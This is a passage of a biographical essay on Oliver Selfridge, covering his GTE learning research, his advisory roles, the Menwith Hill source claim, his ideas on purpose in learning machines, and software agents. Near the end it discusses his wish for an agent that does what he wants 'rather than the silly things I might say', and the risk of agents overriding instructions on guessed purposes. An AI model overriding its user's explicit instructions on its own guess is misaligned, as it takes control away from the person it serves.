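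In 1958 Selfridge had argued that a trainer should get the learner onto the foothills, and these results measure the effect of doing so. The paper also presents easier tasks as a way around the mesa phenomenon, the flat ground that he and Minsky had described in 1960. Barto, Sutton and Anderson had already published the learning method. The emphasis on training was probably Selfridge's, since he was the first author and it fits his earlier work.

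The group also worked on manufacturing. GTE owned the light-bulb maker Sylvania, and in *Application of Connectionist Learning Methods to Manufacturing Process Monitoring*, Franklin, Sutton and Anderson tried to predict defects in the coating of fluorescent bulbs from sensor readings along the production line. They trained their methods on seven days of data from a simulated line and tested them on an eighth day. Their simplest network computed a weighted sum of the readings and adjusted the weights after each error. Its predictions of the percentage of defects were off by 0.737 on average. A second version first put all the readings on a common scale, so that a temperature of 150 degrees would not outweigh readings from a sensor whose values were all below 1. This reduced the average error to 0.259.

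Linear regression, the standard statistical method, did about as well, with an error of 0.244. At one point the paper says that the second network beat regression, but its own figures show regression slightly ahead. The network's advantage was speed. The computation needed for each new set of readings grows in proportion to the number of sensors for the network, but with at least the square of that number for regression. With the 150 sensors the group eventually expected to use, regression would need roughly 150 times as much computation. The network could also learn from each set of readings as it arrived, whereas conventional regression first needed days or weeks of data.

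Franklin, Sutton and Anderson thanked Selfridge in that paper, and he co-wrote an overview of the group's research with Franklin, Sutton and two others, *Connectionist Learning Control at GTE Laboratories* (1990), which also covered links with animal learning and designs for computer chips. Sutton did some of his best-known work at GTE without Selfridge as a co-author. His *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* described Dyna, a design in which a program learns a model of its surroundings and practises on the model as well as in the world. A robot that has bumped into a wall once can then practise avoiding it many times without moving. Selfridge helped to start the group and took part in its research, but its main algorithms came from Sutton and Barto.

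After he retired from GTE, Selfridge worked again at MIT and at BBN, which GTE bought in 1997. He was a senior lecturer at MIT's Media Lab, where Minsky was again a colleague. At BBN, according to the Vineyard Gazette, his projects included software that learned and a pen that left a line blind children could feel, so that they could explore geometry by drawing.

### Advising the government

Selfridge began advising the government in the 1950s. His longest known appointment was to the Scientific Advisory Board of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications. According to biographical notes, he served on the board for 20 years and chaired one of its panels. If he left in 1993, the date usually given, he joined in about 1973. MIT CSAIL calls the panel the Data Security Panel, but in other notes it is the Data Processing Panel. The names suggest different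 jobs, and it is not clear which is right.

The Vineyard Gazette also says he served on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board under Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson. This small group reviewed the work of the CIA and other intelligence agencies for the president. Its members were mostly eminent people such as retired generals, company heads and senior scientists, and Selfridge was only 29 when Eisenhower created it in early 1956.

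He is not on any of four lists of the board's members from those years. The online encyclopedia Surf Wiki lists Eisenhower's first board, and the State Department's *87. Editorial Note* gives the names that Kennedy's White House announced in May 1961. For Johnson's presidency, the CIA's *Source Material-DDS&T Files in Records Center* has a chart from October 1965, and the CIA's *President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board* (1968) has a later list. These lists could miss a brief appointment between their dates, but a man who served under all three presidents should be on at least one of them.

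Selfridge was more likely a consultant to the board or a member of a panel that advised it. Husbands wrote more cautiously that Selfridge had served on "various advisory panels to the White House". A consultant's role would be hard to confirm. State Department historians studied the board's files, but the board later suspended their access and had them return all their copies.

The Vineyard Gazette says that Selfridge ran a study section, a panel of outside experts, for the National Institutes of Health. Its aim was to encourage the use of computers in medicine.

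### Menwith Hill

In July 1980 the British journalists Duncan Campbell and Linda Melvern reported that the NSA was tapping telephone and telex lines across Europe from Menwith Hill, a base in Yorkshire. Britain's Ministry of Defence and Post Office denied it and said the base relayed communications for American forces. In *GCHQ and Me*, Campbell (2015) named Selfridge as "our best source" for the story.

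According to Campbell, a colleague introduced the two journalists to Selfridge in a bar in downtown Washington. Selfridge was then still working with the NSA. He told them he had officially inspected Menwith Hill and that it had elaborate equipment for tapping telephones. He also said powerful cables connected the base to the telephone network, and told the journalists to "go look for them". Campbell and Melvern went back to England, found the connection and photographed it.

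Selfridge had been dead for more than six years when Campbell named him, so he could not confirm or deny the story. The original article, the New Statesman's *America's big ear on Europe*, describes a high-capacity underground cable from the base to a Post Office microwave tower five miles away. That fits the tip Campbell remembered, but it does not show who gave it to him. Campbell also had other sources, including a former NSA analyst and a former British officer who had visited the base.

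Boing Boing's *UK ECHELON journalist* (2015) repeated Campbell's statement without adding evidence. Campbell was at the meeting and had no obvious reason to invent his account, so it deserves some weight, but he is the only known witness to have named Selfridge. If he is right, Selfridge gave journalists secret information about the NSA while advising it, and stayed on its board for another thirteen years.

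### Books and arithmetic for children

Selfridge's interest in how people learn also led him to write for children. He published *Trouble With Dragons*, *All About Mud*, *Fingers Come in Fives* and *Sticks*.

His unpublished "math kits" were more directly about teaching. He meant children to use these short mathematics booklets during the summer holidays, much as they used summer reading lists. According to the Vineyard Gazette, the topics changed and became harder as his youngest daughter, Olivia, grew up. He had used the same approach with the pole-balancing program, which learned easier tasks before harder ones. The Tech reported that he was still working on a series of these books in 2008 and hoped schools might one day use them.

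He was also writing *How Knowledge Began*, about how much of civilisation came from people's drive to understand the cosmos and their place in it. He fell at his home in Belmont, Massachusetts, on 30 November 2008 and died of his injuries in Boston on 3 December, aged 82.

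## What did Selfridge think learning machines lacked?

Selfridge thought that learning machines lacked purpose. In his later work he argued that a program will learn well only if it wants something and cares how it is doing. He made this argument in a 1984 paper on ill-defined systems, whose workings or aims nobody can state exactly, and again in his 1992 keynote address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, published as "The Gardens of Learning" in *AI Magazine* (vol. 14, no. 2, summer 1993). He returned to the subject in 2006, in an article called "Learning and Education" and in his interview with Husbands.

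Selfridge complained to Husbands that people do almost everything better the second time, but it is very hard to think of a task that a computer does better the second time. For example, a payroll program that gets a sum wrong in January will make the same mistake in February. Selfridge wanted software that would notice what it did, remember what it had wanted at the time, and use both to improve how it perceived, planned and acted.

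Selfridge thought AI researchers had turned away from learning in the late 1960s because it seemed too hard. The expert systems of that period, which Edward Feigenbaum and Joshua Lederberg pioneered, applied rules that programmers had drawn from human specialists. In Selfridge's words, "the learning was confined to the people". He admired the work and did not think AI had taken a disastrous direction, but he wanted the people it had attracted to go back to basic questions.

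### Run and twiddle

Selfridge's simplest example of a purposeful system was the gut bacterium *E. coli*. It either runs, swimming roughly straight ahead, or twiddles, tumbling on the spot until it points in a new direction. It is too small to compare the food at its front with the food at its back, so it compares conditions now with conditions a moment ago. If they are improving, it tends to keep running, and if they are getting worse, it is more likely to twiddle.

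The strategy needs only two probabilities, the chance of a twiddle when things are getting better and the chance when they are getting worse. Suppose a bacterium lives in a narrow tube with food at the right-hand end. To use invented numbers, it has a 10% chance of twiddling each second if it is moving right and a 50% chance if it is moving left. After a twiddle it is equally likely to face either way. Its runs then last an average of ten seconds to the right and two seconds to the left, so for every twelve seconds it swims, it gets closer to the food by the distance it covers in eight. If the two probabilities were equal, it would get no closer on average.

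The bacterium doesn't need to know where the food is. It never stops following the rule, so if the food moves, the bacterium follows it. But the rule only helps if there is more food in some places than in others. Where food is spread evenly, nothing gets better or worse as the bacterium moves, so it wanders, much as Selfridge's hill-climbing programs did on flat ground.

Whether this counts as learning depends on the definition. Selfridge told Husbands that he regarded adaptation as a special case of learning. But a bacterium that follows this rule with fixed probabilities is no better at finding food after a thousand runs than after ten. To improve in the way Selfridge wanted, it would have to adjust the probabilities, and it would need some further purpose to judge them by.

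### Purpose structures

A person has many purposes at once, and Selfridge thought their arrangement mattered. He described it as "purposes all the way down and also all the way up". In his example of picking up a cup of coffee, the purpose is to get the coffee to the mouth, and this requires smaller ones, such as finding the cup and moving the arm. Someone who has hurt their right hand will use the left without thinking about it, which changes the smaller purposes but not the larger one.

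He called such an arrangement a purpose structure, a rough hierarchy of changing goals in which higher goals set lower ones. Each level has its own test of success, so the hand succeeds if it grips the cup firmly, and the arm succeeds if the cup arrives. A program organised like this could tell a bad grip from a bad aim, and could replace a method that had stopped working without waiting for a programmer.

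Selfridge was still trying to build such programs in his late seventies. *Adaptation and learning in software agents* (Feurzeig, Montana and colleagues, 2005), which he co-wrote, argued that existing software agents did little beyond what people had programmed them to do, and that they would need purposes before they could evolve the ability to adapt and learn. The team made purpose structures the basic elements of its agents. With funding from DARPA (formerly ARPA), it tried them on controlling traffic lights and directing surveillance drones. The team wanted learning to emerge eventually from the purposes, without anyone having to build it in. A year later, Selfridge told Husbands that he was trying to make his ideas more specific and would see whether he lived long enough to get them into any kind of shape.

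The vaguest part of Selfridge's argument was about caring. Parents raise children by encouraging them, he said, but nobody can encourage a computer program, because it "doesn't give a shit". He anticipated the reply that a program built to win as many games as possible does care about winning. "Well, yes, sort of", he answered, but that was only the beginning. He gave no test for distinguishing a program that cares from one that merely has a goal. On the most practical reading, a caring program would keep track of how well it was doing at every level and revise its smaller goals when they stopped serving the larger ones. A programmer could try to build this, whether or not the program feels anything.

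### One score or many

An evaluation function scores how well a learning system performs. Selfridge told Husbands that a learner needed several purposes at different levels, and several ways of judging them, rather than just one evaluation function.

He illustrated the danger with a traffic light. A program that controls the light only to minimise average delay might keep one car waiting for ten minutes, because letting it through would hold up so many others. The figures he printed do not actually produce this result. Holding the car costs 600 car-seconds of waiting and saves the other drivers only 300, so the program would let it through. The example does work if letting the car through would cost 300 other drivers 3 seconds each:

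| Choice | Who waits | Total delay (car-seconds) | Sum of squared delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the one car | 1 car for 600 seconds | 600 | 360,000 |
| Let it through | 300 cars for 3 seconds each | 900 | 2,700 |

The number of cars is the same either way, so the choice with the lower total delay also has the lower average, and the program holds the car. It would do so for any wait under fifteen minutes. Squaring each delay before adding reverses the choice, because one long wait then counts for far more than many short ones. By that measure, the program should let the car through if it would otherwise wait more than about 52 seconds.

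But the sum of squares is also a single evaluation function. The example therefore shows the problem with a badly chosen score, not with using only one. A designer can combine many goals, such as reducing noise, accidents and ambulance delays, into one score by giving each a weight. Sutton, who had worked in Selfridge's group at GTE, later defended this view as the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time.

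Selfridge's remaining arguments are mainly practical. In an ill-defined system, nobody knows the right score beforehand, and the designer may think of squaring the delays only after a driver has sat at a traffic light for ten minutes. The right weights also change. A score that suits the morning rush may be wrong during a flood, and a designer who wants one formula to cover both has to foresee the flood. A single number can also show that something went badly without showing which part was at fault, whereas a program that judges its grip and its aim separately can identify which to correct. These are reasons to build a learner that keeps its purposes separate and can revise them, though they don't prove that a single score cannot express what people want.

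Results since 2006 count against the stronger claim, that software will learn well only if it has purposes of its own. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that started from the rules of chess and trained by playing itself, with the result of each game as feedback. It became stronger than any human player. Large language models acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict the next piece of text, so they also have one score to improve. Selfridge could fairly have answered that chess has a clear result and text has a definite next word, while running a city's traffic has neither. Still, learning to predict text has produced a far wider range of abilities than his argument would suggest.

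He also objected to optimising, even with a good score. "But we don't optimize, we improve", he told Husbands. He credited Minsky with the saying that the best is the enemy of the good, though it is much older and usually attributed to Voltaire. Looking for the best solution assumes that the world will stay the same, and it does not. Traffic light timings that are perfect in August are wrong in September, when the schools open. This is a good argument against finding an optimum once and then stopping, but a weaker one against methods that keep adjusting, including the reinforcement learning that his own group at GTE had worked on.

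### Teaching a program to count

Selfridge expected that people would one day educate their systems more than program them. He demonstrated this on a small scale with COUNT, a program that learns to count a row of objects. In May 1981 he visited a researcher and explained the idea, and the researcher then helped turn it into a classroom exercise called FINGER. Poplog's *TEACH FINGER* (1983), the instructions for the exercise, shows how the teaching works.

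The program has a row of blocks, a finger that points at one of them, and a counter. It can move the finger one place left or right, or raise or lower the counter by one. It can also repeat any action until it can go no further, for instance until the finger reaches the end of the row. The teacher gives the program only a goal, such as "finger on block 5, counter at 5", and the program tries combinations of actions, shortest first, until one works or it has tried 120. It saves a successful plan as a new action, which it can use in longer plans.

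Suppose there are seven blocks, the finger is on the third and the counter stands at 17. The teacher wants the finger on the last block and the counter at 7. With only the original actions, the shortest plan has nine parts: run the counter down to zero, add one seven times, and run the finger to the right. The program has eight choices for each part, since it can do any of the four actions once or repeatedly. There are more than 19 million plans with fewer than nine parts, so the program stops long before it reaches this one. Even if it found this plan, the plan would only count to seven.

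A teacher can get it there with three easier goals:

1. Ask for the finger to the left of the first block and the counter at zero. The program finds that repeated moves left and repeated subtractions will do it, and saves the plan. Call this plan "reset".
2. Ask for the finger one place further right and the counter one higher. The program saves "move right, add one". Call this "step".
3. Ask for the finger on the last block and the counter showing the number of blocks. The program can now reach the goal with a plan of two parts, "reset" followed by repeated "step".

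The last plan counts any row that fits within the counter's range, from any starting position. But the teacher has to watch for lucky successes. If the finger happens to start on the first block, a single move left completes the finger's half of the first goal, and the program may save a plan that fails from anywhere else. The program therefore prints its list of actions after each success, so the teacher can see what it has learned and choose the next exercise accordingly.

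COUNT is good evidence for Selfridge's view of teaching, because the order of the lessons turns a hopeless search into a short one. It supports his view of purpose much less, because the teacher chooses every goal and the program has no reason of its own to count.

### An agent that does what its user wants

Selfridge planned software assistants that would work out some of their goals for themselves. According to The Tech, he said at a meeting organised by IBM that he wanted an agent that could learn and adapt as he might. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts in them on someone's behalf. His would infer his current purposes from working for him and "do as I want rather than the silly things I might say".

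A person who tells an agent to cancel everything on Friday probably does not mean the hospital appointment. An agent that understood why its user wanted the day free would leave the appointment alone, or at least ask. But inferring purposes is also risky. Someone who works until midnight every day may not want an agent to plan their diary as if they always will, and an agent that overrides an instruction based on its guess about the user's purpose will sometimes be wrong. Selfridge's formula does not specify when the agent should act on its guess and when it should check with the user.

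In 1968 Licklider and Robert Taylor, who later headed ARPA's computing programme, had described an imagined assistant of this kind in an article on the computer as a means of communication. They named it OLIVER after Selfridge, whom they called the originator of the concept. The Tech spells out the name as On-Line Interactive Vicarious Expediter and Responder. OLIVER would deal with minor matters for its owner, learn who the owner's friends were and what the owner valued, and serve the owner better with experience.

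The Tech also reported that people credit Selfridge with coining the term "intelligent agents" for such programs. He did not invent the phrase, since John Locke wrote in the 1690s that the word "person" applies only to intelligent agents who are capable of law, happiness and misery. It is more plausible that Selfridge was the first to use "agent" as a word for software. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, wrote in Scientific American in 1984 that the idea came from McCarthy in the mid-1950s and that Selfridge coined the term a few years later. Kay was writing about 25 years after the event, and he and Licklider disagreed about whose idea it was. In their accounts, Selfridge is an early source of the concept or the word, but neither man credits him with the full phrase "intelligent agents".

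Maes (1994) listed "software agents", "interface agents" and "knobots" as names researchers used for these programs, and called an agent adaptive if it gets better at achieving its goals with experience. Selfridge wanted that too, but he also wanted an agent's goals to change as it learned about its user.

### His forecasts

Selfridge admitted that a prediction about chess he had expected to come true in five years took 35. If he meant the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world champion Garry Kasparov, he made the prediction in about 1962. Deep Blue won mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, using chess knowledge that people had supplied, so its victory owed little to the kind of learning Selfridge cared about.

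In 2006 Selfridge told Husbands that AI would acquire some sort of reward structure that let it learn in a more sophisticated way, though he did not say when. People would then educate their systems, which would work "spectacularly well", and pieces of software would also teach each other. He did not expect a single breakthrough to be enough, and he thought the work would have to make money for someone because funds for basic research were so scarce. He also did not expect much help from detailed models of single nerve cells, which he considered too many steps away from intelligence.

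Much of this has happened. Selfridge said in 2006 that nobody could yet usefully praise or reward a system. Developers now routinely train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and use the output of large models to teach smaller ones. His complaint about the second attempt has remained valid for longer. In the 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton wrote that language-based systems typically carried little or nothing over from one exchange to the next, and so could not adapt over time. They proposed agents that learn continuously from the results of their own actions. The reward would still be a single number, but the user's goals would determine which measurements went into it, and the user's feedback could correct it. This would partly meet Selfridge's demand for changing purposes.

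Selfridge also believed in 2006 that computers would eventually challenge people in every intellectual respect. He did not present this to Husbands as a danger, and the problems he raised in that interview were programs full of errors they could not correct and a shortage of research money. He was describing a more useful assistant, not warning of a catastrophe, when he mentioned the silly things he might say. His remark still resembles a present-day concern of AI safety researchers, that a powerful system could follow an instruction literally and against the wishes of the person who gave it.
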